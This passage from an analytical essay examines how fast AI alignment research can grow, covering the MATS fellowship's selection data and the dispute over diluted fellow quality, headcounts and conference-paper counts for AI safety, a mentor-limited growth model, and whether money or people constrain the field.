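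The benefits may also take decades to appear. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) discusses a simulation in which the government spends an additional 0.1% of GDP on research each year for ten years. By the end, GDP per person is about 0.1% higher, about enough to offset that year's additional spending, and the projected benefits continue after the spending stops. These findings support spending more on research, but they don't address whether the NIH should have doubled its budget in five years instead of ten.

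### Why a sudden rise costs more

Freeman and Van Reenen think it should have moved more slowly. When a field expands, laboratories have to hire and train people and install equipment, which disrupts existing work. Freeman and Van Reenen assume these adjustment costs rise faster than the rate of expansion, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one.

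Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and a funder wants to increase the total to 1,500. The table compares reaching that total in two years and in ten, assuming adjustment costs rise with the square of the number of researchers added each year.

| | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers added per year | 250 | 50 |
| Recruits needed per year during the expansion | 300–313 | 100–123 |
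| Recruits needed per year afterwards | 75 | 75 |
| Total adjustment cost (ten-year plan = 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Additional years of research in the first decade | 4,750 | 2,750 |

The time it takes to train people makes the sudden expansion worse. Suppose training takes five years and each year as many students start as there are vacancies. About 613 people start during the two-year expansion. When they finish, the field needs only 150 recruits over two years, so there are about four candidates for each post. Under the ten-year plan, everyone who starts in the first five years finishes while the field is still growing. Those who start later finish after growth has stopped, when there are about three candidates for every two posts. The field could avoid this smaller surplus by slowing its growth gradually at the end.

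The rapid expansion could still be worth its additional cost if people need results soon, because it provides 2,000 more years of research in the first decade. That figure doesn't subtract the time that experienced researchers would lose to training so many recruits. The fivefold difference in adjustment costs depends on the assumption that they rise with the square of the rate of expansion. Studies of company research have found substantial adjustment costs, but if these rose only in proportion to the rate, they would be the same for both plans.

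Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding money to each grant for universities to save, so that they can support laboratories when budgets stop growing. They also favour younger scientists over equally able older ones, because the younger ones have more years to use what they learn from a project. A reserve could carry a laboratory through a few lean years, but it would not create permanent posts for everyone the boom had trained.

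## The MATS fellowship: many applicants, few mentors and a dispute over dilution

American biomedicine trained far more people than it had permanent posts for. AI alignment research also has a shortage at the entry stage, where more beginners want supervision than can get it. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors for about three months, made offers to about one in 17 of its applicants for summer 2026. People who know the programme well disagree about whether its fellows have become better or worse as it has grown.

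### From five participants to 120

Ryan Kidd, who now helps to run MATS, recalled on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that he was one of five participants in its pilot programme. MATS first opened applications to the public in summer 2022. Fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks, and some continue for another six months or more. As of late 2026, MATS gives each fellow a stipend of $19,200, computing worth $24,000, and free housing and food.

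| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | about 1.2 |

The number of mentors grew five-fold while the number of fellows roughly doubled. Some of this difference may come from how MATS counts researchers who supervise fellows jointly, but a shortage of volunteers alone can't explain the programme's limits. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, while MATS planned to take 80 fellows. Twelve advisers from research organisations, AI companies and funders rated the prospective mentors. MATS accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research topics. It chose these cut-offs partly to reach 80 fellows. MATS could have tried to fill all 223 places, but many of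 the additional fellows would have worked with mentors whom the advisers rated lower.

Mentors have since faced stiffer competition. Kidd (2025) reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers MATS "deployed" was growing only 1.25-fold. In the comments, Kidd added that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. The acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% counting only completed applications.

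### The 2026 applications

The most detailed figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), a collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. It names no author or publisher, but it uses MATS's internal application records and mentor ratings and advises on how to choose the next cohort, so it almost certainly comes from MATS or someone working for it. A remark about notes "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did at least part of the work. Several of the written conclusions contradict the tables, so the figures here come from the tables.

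*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of these analyses, traces the applicants for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview, or ranked directly | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
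| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model ran the first screen and removed people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications. For experimental research, which attracted the most applicants, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Research experience counted in full if it was directly relevant to the projects on offer, and at 85% or 60% if it was less relevant. The people with the best scores could then apply to particular mentors.

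The last two rows of the table help show how far MATS could expand. Mentors ranked 63 people who were put on the waiting list instead of receiving an offer. If those mentors had time for them, MATS could have taken 50% more fellows without giving any mentor someone they hadn't wanted.

The number of applicants has grown more slowly than Kidd's figure implies. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026 (seven of them duplicates), growth of about 37% a year rather than 80%. Kidd may have included unfinished applications or measured from an earlier year.

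### How well applications predict mentors' ratings

Mentors rate their fellows on knowledge of their research area, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses information from the applications to predict the average of the four ratings. Explained variance is the share of the differences between fellows that the prediction accounts for, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

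| Cohort | Fellows in the sample | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 0.08 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.34 |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 0.26 |

The written summary gives the explained variance as under 25% in every cohort, but this is true only of the first. The larger figures probably overstate how accurate the predictions are, though. In a sample of 55 people, seven irrelevant predictors would explain about 13% of the variance by chance. If each feature the analysis lists counts as one predictor, correcting for this lowers the three figures to about 2%, 26% and 15%.

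Other features of the data make applications look less useful than they are. The samples include only people MATS accepted, and predictions work less well within a strictly selected group. Height, for example, predicts who can play professional basketball much better than it predicts who is best among the professionals. Each mentor also rates only a few fellows, so differences in how strictly mentors rate add variation that no application could predict.

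The coding test that MATS used until 2026 influenced selection without identifying the best researchers. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares accepted and rejected applicants in three cohorts. In randomly chosen pairs of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted one had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02).

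The 2026 scoring system has so far passed only an easier test, predicting which applicants mentors would rank. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors were more likely to rank applicants with higher scores, and almost never ranked anyone from the lowest-scoring tenth of those who reached them. But among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by the AI company Anthropic, the score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the results. These 87 had also been through a strict selection, so the true relationship could be stronger.

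### Rejecting people near the line

Weak prediction matters a great deal when choosing between applicants with similar scores, but little when their scores are far apart. For example, an application score might explain a quarter of the variance in later performance (a correlation of 0.5). If two applicants' scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the lower scorer will then perform better about 48% of the time. This falls to 34% with a gap of one standard deviation and 21% with a gap of two.

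We can apply the same correlation to the whole 2026 pool if we assume that scores and performance follow bell curves. If MATS had made offers to the 126 applicants with the highest scores and then doubled the programme by accepting the next 126, the second group would have performed about 0.3 standard deviations worse on average. A random member of the second group would have done better than a random member of the first about 40% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the gap would be about 0.45 standard deviations, and the member of the second group would do better about a third of the time.

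By the same calculation, a programme accepting only the first group would turn away about six in ten of the applicants who would have been in the top 1% for performance, or about a third of them if the correlation were 0.7. These rejections matter a lot when a few people contribute far more than the rest. A modest expansion would therefore lower average quality only slightly and admit some exceptional people whom the current process misses.

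The results for 2026 are roughly consistent with this. MATS sent mentors 118 additional applicants with low scores, and mentors still ranked 11% of them, compared with 24% of everyone who reached that stage. In an earlier comment, written when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd said that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety research, who couldn't find anything better.

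MATS encourages rejected applicants to apply again, and returning applicants do better than first-time ones. But an applicant may take a different job while waiting six months for another chance, and each additional application takes reviewers' time.

### Have the fellows become better or worse?

In his essay, Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about diluting the field. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied that people a programme tries to filter out will learn to look like the people it wants, which makes selection less reliable for everyone. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standard with every cohort for four years. Habryka said it was "very very obvious" that the median fellow had become worse. He said that by the end of the programme, half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival.

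Drawing on his own experience, Kidd disputed the claim about half the fellows. He cited the falling acceptance rate and said that measures of technical ability, such as mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores, had consistently risen. He conceded that the average fellow probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about AI safety strategy than three years earlier, but he thought this was good.

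The acceptance rate is weak evidence for either of them. If a thousand unsuitable people apply and MATS rejects them all, the rate falls but the cohort stays the same. Habryka pointed out that his own theory also predicts a falling rate, because it assumes more people are trying to get in.

Mentors' ratings are more informative. The figures below come from *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

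| Cohort | Ratings | Mean rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Only the first three cohorts in the table had finished when Kidd made his claim, and their ratings show no steady rise. Ratings may have risen in earlier cohorts, which the table leaves out. The winter 2026 mean is the highest, but chance could explain its lead over summer 2024. The ratings also don't show the continuous decline that Habryka described. However, a mentor who compares each fellow with other recent fellows would give similar ratings even if the quality of the whole group had changed.

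Coding scores are also weak evidence for Kidd's case, since they don't predict what mentors think of a fellow's work. Publication records can't yet settle the dispute, because recent fellows have had less time to publish.

### How both could be right

Kidd and Habryka are largely measuring different things. If fellows' average skill at running experiments rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 while their average understanding of AI risk fell from 8 to 5, both men would be right. Kidd agreed with Habryka that more mentors now care mainly about a fellow's ability to carry out research rather than knowledge of strategy. Such mentors will choose strong experimenters and rate them highly.

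Mentors rate research skill and knowledge of AI safety separately, but these ratings can't show whether one has risen while the other fell, because mentors give each fellow similar marks for everything. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60% to 80% of the variation in the four ratings to a single overall impression. MATS separately collects scores for fellows' written research plans, but these correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings, and the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over three cohorts. So people inside the programme don't have one agreed measure of a good fellow.

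A commenter suggested another reason why the fellows might have changed. The first cohorts could draw on people who had cared about AI safety for years but had never had such an opportunity, and most of them have now applied. Suppose there are 200 such people when a programme begins and 30 more each year. A programme with 60 places a year could fill them all from this group for more than six years. A programme with 200 places could do so for only one year. It could fill 60 places this way in the second year and 30, or 15%, in each year after that. The typical fellow would then know less about AI risk at the start, even if the programme's technical standards had stayed the same or risen.

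The average may also be the wrong thing to compare. Someone who attended both the 2023 and 2025 summer programmes thought that quality had slipped slightly, and that the earlier cohort had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. A small cohort whose ability varies widely can contain more exceptional people than a larger one with a higher average. For example, if 60 early fellows had an average ability of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 120 later ones had an average of 5.3 with a standard deviation of 1, we would expect 1.4 of the early fellows to score above 8, but only 0.4 of the later ones.

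The same person had met fellows in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about whether AI could threaten human survival, though most fellows were very concerned about it. MATS has since begun to test for this. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, its 2026 application asked applicants to rank risks from AI and gave up to 100 points for agreeing with a reference ranking. Such a test could reject people who have never considered the question, but it could also reward those who have learned which answer MATS prefers.

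Habryka and a MATS mentor also disagreed about how much a researcher's motives matter. Habryka was very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't care deeply about the risk. The mentor replied that he would rather have people who want to understand how intelligence works, whatever their motives. But he saw few such people at the latest poster session, where most projects struck him as shallow. He blamed the incentives, because fellows who need a job after three months gain more from finishing a project than from thinking carefully about a hard problem.

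### Growth and the loss of shared knowledge

Kidd had addressed similar worries in a 2023 post for MATS. Critics thought programmes like MATS would produce more researchers than there were jobs, help AI companies build more powerful systems, and fill the field with people who repeated their mentors' opinions.

On jobs, he replied that alumni had started three teams or organisations that were hiring others, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He expected more employers to appear as interest in AI grew. This answer depends on alumni creating jobs about as quickly as MATS trains people. In 23 interviews with employers and funders in late 2025, MATS still found that hiring was extremely selective.

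On capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, Kidd argued that most fellows would have gone into machine learning anyway. He also valued one additional safety researcher as highly as five to ten additional capabilities researchers. In 2025 he estimated that about 80% of alumni worked on AI safety and about 2% on capabilities at leading AI companies. If the two kinds of researcher had equal and opposite effects, the capabilities researchers would cancel about 2.5% of the safety researchers' benefit. If each capabilities researcher did ten times as much harm as a safety researcher did good, they would cancel about a quarter of it.

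To discourage unthinking agreement with mentors, MATS required fellows to explain in writing which danger their project addressed and how it would help. It also expected them to know what an introductory course on AI safety teaches. The person who attended in 2023 and 2025 recalls having to take such a course before the first programme but not the second.

In his 2025 essay, Kidd argued that the field could protect its standards as it grew by being strict about grants, advanced programmes and what appears on forums. He expected the total benefit to rise even if average quality fell, which would be true as long as weaker newcomers did not reduce what existing researchers contribute.

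One reply to Kidd described how newcomers could reduce what others achieve. It referred to "Eternal September", Usenet users' name for the flood of new members that reached the online discussion network in 1993 and never stopped. Before then, newcomers had arrived each September with the university year and gradually learned the network's customs. A field can similarly absorb people only if they arrive slowly enough to learn from existing members. Selection also takes up skilled people's time, and beginners need good peers to learn from before they are ready for a programme like MATS.

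The faster the field grows, the fewer experienced people there are for each newcomer. If nobody leaves, there are four for each newcomer when the field grows by 25% a year and one when it doubles in a year. If it triples in a year, there are two newcomers for every experienced person. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which means growth of 33% to 78% a year. There would be three experienced people for each newcomer at the slower rate and about 1.3 at the faster rate.

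### The median researcher problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed another way growth could do harm, which he calls the "median researcher problem". He argues that roughly average researchers, not the best ones, mostly determine which ideas spread through a field. If most researchers understand statistics poorly, work with bad statistics will become popular even though the best researchers can see its flaws. He concludes that a small, unusually able community can outperform a much larger field.

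If he is right, dilution can reduce a field's total output. Newcomers with poorer judgement would shift attention, jobs and funding towards weaker ideas, so good work by existing researchers would have less effect.

Readers raised several objections:

- Average researchers may recognise the best ones and follow them. This is easiest in engineering, where anyone can see whether a machine works, and harder where judging research takes nearly as much skill as doing it.
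- Influence is very unequal. The heads of laboratories and the people who train many students may shape a field much more than its typical member does.
- Researchers sometimes know that their methods are poor but continue because their careers reward it. More able recruits would face the same incentives.
- Some subjects have noisy data and a public that is eager for answers, which can produce unreliable results whoever works on them.

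The first objection is weaker for alignment research than for most engineering, because nobody can yet check directly whether a method would control an AI system much more capable than today's. The second is stronger at MATS, because its advisers choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows, so the typical fellow has little say over what the programme studies. This protects the programme only while the advisers choose well, and some of today's fellows will later become mentors, reviewers and employers. One critic of Kidd's essay thought the problem had already reached the mentors, and accused MATS of replacing people who worked on the real difficulties with others who worked on easy but useless problems. Kidd disagreed and said a committee of experts had guided the choice of mentors. The critic also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered.

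### What alumni do afterwards

In late 2026, MATS reported that 75% of its pre-2026 participants were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. It also counted more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations in total. Kidd estimated in 2025 that about 10% of alumni had founded something and that 22% were working on AI safety at for-profit companies.

A survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 gave even better results but is less reliable. MATS could match 106 of the 123 respondents to a recent cohort. Of these 106, 64% had published something since the programme and about 95% had links to an AI safety organisation. But alumni chose whether to answer, and those with good news had more reason to. For example, if 40% of alumni replied, and 95% of them were in the field compared with only 62% of those who didn't reply, the true figure for all alumni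 would be 75%.

The survey's figures on employers are also probably wrong. About 81% of respondents are listed under leading AI companies, but Kidd estimates that only 22% of alumni did safety work at any for-profit company and 2% worked on capabilities at the leading ones. The categories may overlap or include past collaborations, so they are not a good guide to where alumni work.

Even an accurate employment rate wouldn't show how much MATS had added, because some fellows would have worked on alignment anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might otherwise have done, allowing more than one answer, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, whom MATS could identify from the scores it already has.

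When the survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV or a reference may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets a job. When candidates differ, either can also help an employer find the better one.

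## AI alignment research, 2015 to 2026: its size, its output and how fast it can grow

Nobody keeps a register of everyone who works on AI alignment, although MATS knows how many fellows it has trained. The best counts cover technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related work such as preventing misuse of AI models.

### How many people work on it

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, compared with about 300 in 2022. It estimates that roughly another 500 FTEs worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Its author found 70 technical organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and publications. The UK government's AI Security Institute had the most staff, with 50, but more than half of the organisations had five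 or fewer.

A curve fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025 shows the number of safety researchers growing by 21% a year. The true rate was probably higher, because the method assumes that every organisation has always had its 2025 staff, and so it misses hiring at existing organisations and records growth only when a new one is founded. For example, it counts Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, as having 30 safety researchers from that year on.

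For 2015, the method gives about 50 FTEs. Someone who was around the field at the time guessed at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 50 to 600 in ten years is 28% a year, and from 30 to 600 it is 35%. The two separate counts, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply 26% a year. Some of that increase may come from a more thorough search, since the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

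The figure of 600 is probably also too low. An academic who works on technical safety objected that it measures staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many people at universities. The same critic thought it left out Chinese institutes. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* finds Chinese organisations less prominent in safety than in other AI research, so this second gap may be smaller than China's overall share of AI research would suggest. Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years keep rising, and suggested that if the latest figure is too low by as much as the earlier ones were, the field is 50% to 100% larger, or 900 to 1,200 people.

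Safety researchers at AI companies are especially hard to count. The list has 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, but other reports put the company's safety staff at about 200. The larger figure may include people who moderate content or write policy. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a similarly broad definition and still concluded that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online wiki page, quotes a much higher estimate of "several thousand people" from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but this covers everyone working on major AI risks.

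Other errors inflate the count. One organisation appears twice in the list, and some staff at safety organisations don't do research. These errors are small compared with the likely omissions, so the true number in 2025 may well have been above 1,000.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. If growth continued at 21% to 26%, a count using the 2025 method would have been about 730 to 760 by September 2026.

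### Papers at machine learning conferences

A more recent count covers all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 on. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
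| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 83-fold between 2019 and 2025, as the conferences grew 4.5-fold and safety's share of their papers grew 18-fold. The sharpest rise came in 2024, a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT. By then many machine learning researchers had switched to language models, and how these models behave had become an ordinary research topic.

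"AI safety" has no sharp definition, and this count uses a broad one. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, makes up 28% of the papers, and methods of training models to behave as intended make up 20%. Another quarter are about adversarial robustness and red-teaming, in which researchers try to trick a model into misbehaving. Some of those papers have little to do with alignment.

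### Why papers per researcher misleads

The conference papers and the headcount describe different groups of people, so an estimate of λ that combines them is almost certainly wrong. Between 2022 and 2025, the headcount doubled while the number of papers rose 15.5-fold, taking papers per FTE from 0.16 to 1.24. Under the formula Y = R^λ, this gives a λ of about 4, which would mean increasing returns and is far above the value for any of the older fields.

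Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 (16%) had a known link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but including them would raise the 2026 share to only about 17%. Most of the growth in papers has therefore come from researchers whom the headcount was not designed to include. Even a paper with a link may come from someone outside the headcount, such as a university researcher who thanks a funder for a grant.

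The mismatch also distorts comparisons between organisations. OpenAI's researchers appear on 74 of the safety papers and Anthropic's on 51. The headcount lists 15 FTEs at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, which would make OpenAI seem nearly four times as productive per FTE. More likely, the headcount misses many of OpenAI's authors, and Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on its own website.

Many other groups also publish reports, preprints and blog posts instead of conference papers. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are on AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them. Yet the headcount includes ten people at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that specialises in it. If a control researcher submitted work to conferences instead of writing it up in blog posts, measured output would rise without any additional research.

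The people who made the count suggest that funders should now try to improve existing researchers' work instead of simply adding papers and people. Their data show that safety research can grow without dedicated organisations. But the classifier did not rate how much each paper would help prevent a catastrophe, a task its makers found language models did poorly. If most of the outside papers have little bearing on alignment, adding to the field's own staff could still be valuable.

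### Growth limited by mentors

Newcomers to alignment research usually learn from someone experienced, so the number of mentors may set a limit on how fast the field can grow. Suppose there are M mentors and each trains s people a year. A share q of those people become mentors themselves after T years, and a share δ of mentors leave each year. The number of mentors then changes at the rate

dM/dt = s × q × M(t − T) − δ × M(t)

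The first term contains the number of mentors T years ago, because today's new mentors started their training then. If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate g, there were only e^(−gT) times as many at that time. Dividing by M gives

g + δ = s × q × e^(−gT)

The values s = 1.2, q = 0.25, T = 3 and δ = 0.05 are illustrative assumptions, although 1.2 is about the number of fellows per mentor at MATS in summer 2026. With these values, the average mentor stays for 20 years and trains 24 people, six of whom become mentors. Solving the equation numerically gives a g of about 0.145. The table shows how g changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

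| Assumptions | g | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.145 | 16% | 4.8 |
| Each mentor trains 2.4 people a year | 0.24 | 27% | 2.9 |
| Trainees become mentors after 1.5 years | 0.18 | 20% | 3.9 |
| 10% of mentors leave each year | 0.11 | 12% | 6.1 |
| Only one trainee in eight becomes a mentor | 0.07 | 7% | 9.7 |

Doubling the number of trainees helps more than halving the training time, but only if the additional trainees are as likely as the others to become mentors. Growth depends on s and q only through their product, so if mentors took twice as many trainees and each was half as likely to become a mentor, growth would not change. If each was 31% less likely, like the students trained late in their mentors' careers in the study by Malmgren and colleagues, g would rise to only about 0.19.

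An increase in training also takes T years to produce any new mentors. If every mentor started taking twice as many people in 2027, the first additional mentors would appear in 2030, and until then the existing mentors would do all the training.

With the other assumptions unchanged, growth of 21% a year requires each mentor to train 1.7 people annually. Kidd's target of a field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years requires 3.2 for tenfold growth and 14 for hundredfold growth. Some mentors might manage 3.2, but training 14 new people a year would amount to teaching a class.

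The model's most important omission is mentors who arrive from other fields. If such arrivals equalled 10% of existing mentors each year, g would rise from 0.145 to 0.21, or 23% a year. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two new programmes aimed at such people, a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship called M3 for senior security professionals. Ten arrivals a year would add 10% to a field with 100 mentors but only 5% to one with 200, so the inflow has to grow with the number of mentors to have the same effect.

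The model also leaves out the research that mentors give up to teach and any shortage of jobs for people who finish training. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a technical AI safety fellowship in 2026, about three for every researcher in the extrapolated headcount. Some fellowships are short or remote, some people attend more than one, and many mentors work at universities or companies that the headcount doesn't cover. Even so, the estimate suggests that the field already introduces more people to research than it can employ. If so, q may matter more than s, because another fellowship place adds little to long-term growth if the fellow can't find a job in which to gain experience.

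### Whether money or people limit growth

Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do and what risks they pose. She told Business Insider that METR would ideally become many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find the people (reported in Chinese in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, August 2026). METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000. It had 35 staff, compared with 31 FTEs in the 2025 headcount, so it seems to have grown more slowly than the field as a whole.

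Funders describe the same problem. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone. That is about $900,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count of technical and non-technical staff. The comparison is rough, because many of them work for companies or governments and grants also pay for computing, but it suggests that the field is not short of money overall.

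Spending it well also takes skilled people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If they handled $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at the same funder, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. But when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start.

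Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company had already pledged 5% of its shares to philanthropy and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. These sums are for philanthropy of every kind, and AI safety may receive only a small part of them.

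*We need unhobbled donors* replies that it is too early to stop worrying about money, because the new wealth will arrive slowly and unevenly, and some neglected projects won't appeal to the largest funders. Funding is already concentrated. Safety papers at the three conferences acknowledge Open Philanthropy 120 times and the next most common philanthropic funder 10 times. If one funder can't support a certain kind of project, the project's leader may have no other source of money, however much the field has in total. METR refuses money from leading AI companies and their employees to stay independent, which rules out much of the new wealth.

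Funding could also disappear, because several large donors to AI safety hold much of their wealth in AI. A crash could cut off the field's funding just as new laboratories had finished hiring, much as happened to American biomedicine after 2003. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might matter less than it seems, since it would probably mean slower progress in AI and less urgency.

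For an established organisation such as METR, then, people were the tighter limit in 2026. But a shortage of people depends partly on what they are offered. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its pay was similar to AI companies' pay, except that it could not offer shares. He thought more AI company employees might join if governments set up a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then expand very quickly. Those employees already have the technical skills, so the mentor model would not fully apply to them.

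Regulation would also create more work. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require outside auditors to check AI companies' compliance every year and evaluate their models for catastrophic risks roughly every four months. She reports that too few people are qualified to do this. Six of METR's staff, about a sixth of the organisation, already have employee-like access to an AI company for this kind of work. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing a "really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

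When one organisation hires, the field may not grow. A recruiter for METR said that only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety. A critic recognised about half of the names as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, working on projects or looking for them. Both could be right. If METR gave a first stable job to people who had been moving between short projects, it added to the field's work even though the people were not new.

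### The argument for faster growth

METR's Neev Parikh said he would be very happy if the field became ten times larger. At the model's starting rate of 0.145, that would take 16 years. People who want faster growth usually point to how small the field is. Britain had about 690,900 full-time jobs in environmental work in 2023, and the Apollo programme employed roughly 400,000 people. Research that makes AI more capable may also be growing faster than safety research, at an estimated 30% to 40% a year. If capabilities research grew at 35% a year and safety research at 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would halve in a little over six years.

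Comparisons with Apollo or the climate workforce show how much society is willing to spend on a large problem, but not what the next alignment researcher would achieve, because most of those workers were building things rather than looking for new ideas. The headcount's author gives Newton's law of gravitation, which one person discovered, as the opposite extreme, and thinks that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader answered that the field should still prefer having too many people to having too few, because too little alignment research would do far more harm than some wasted salaries. This is a good argument for accepting low average output, but not for growing so fast that newcomers take up the time of the people doing the best work, which could reduce total output.

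The claim that safety research is falling behind is also uncertain. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. Dedicated safety organisations may be growing more slowly than the AI industry while the wider research community does more safety work.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, has argued that some alignment research takes years however many people work on it, because each step depends on understanding gained from the one before. He has used this argument mainly to object to research that speeds up AI in order to help alignment, since additional researchers can't make up for the lost years.

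Suppose that solving a problem takes five years of work in sequence, followed by 1,000 researcher-years that any number of people can share. A field of 100 people needs 5 + 10 = 15 years. With 200 people it needs 10 years, with 1,000 it needs 6, and no field of any size can finish in less than 5. Doubling the field from 1,000 people to 2,000 saves only six months, compared with the five years saved by doubling it from 100 to 200.

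Now suppose that, in each expansion, training newcomers takes up a fifth of the time of the people doing the sequential work. Their part then takes 6.25 years instead of 5. The field that grew from 100 to 200 would still finish 3.75 years earlier than if it hadn't grown, but the one that grew from 1,000 to 2,000 would finish nine months later. So Soares's argument is a strong reason to protect certain researchers from teaching, but a reason against growth only when little divisible work remains. Alignment now has plenty of divisible work, including testing each new model and repeating earlier experiments on it.

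Growth is also sequential, because newcomers take years to become mentors and can't train a second generation until they do. If the sequential research succeeded in five years and the field had not grown in the meantime, few people would be available to carry out the work it made possible.

### Growing without agreed foundations

Alignment researchers don't agree on which approaches are worth pursuing, which is another reason for caution. Cold fusion attracted many researchers but never became a connected field, because they had no solid result to build on. If alignment grows rapidly, hundreds of researchers could likewise commit their careers to an approach that doesn't work.

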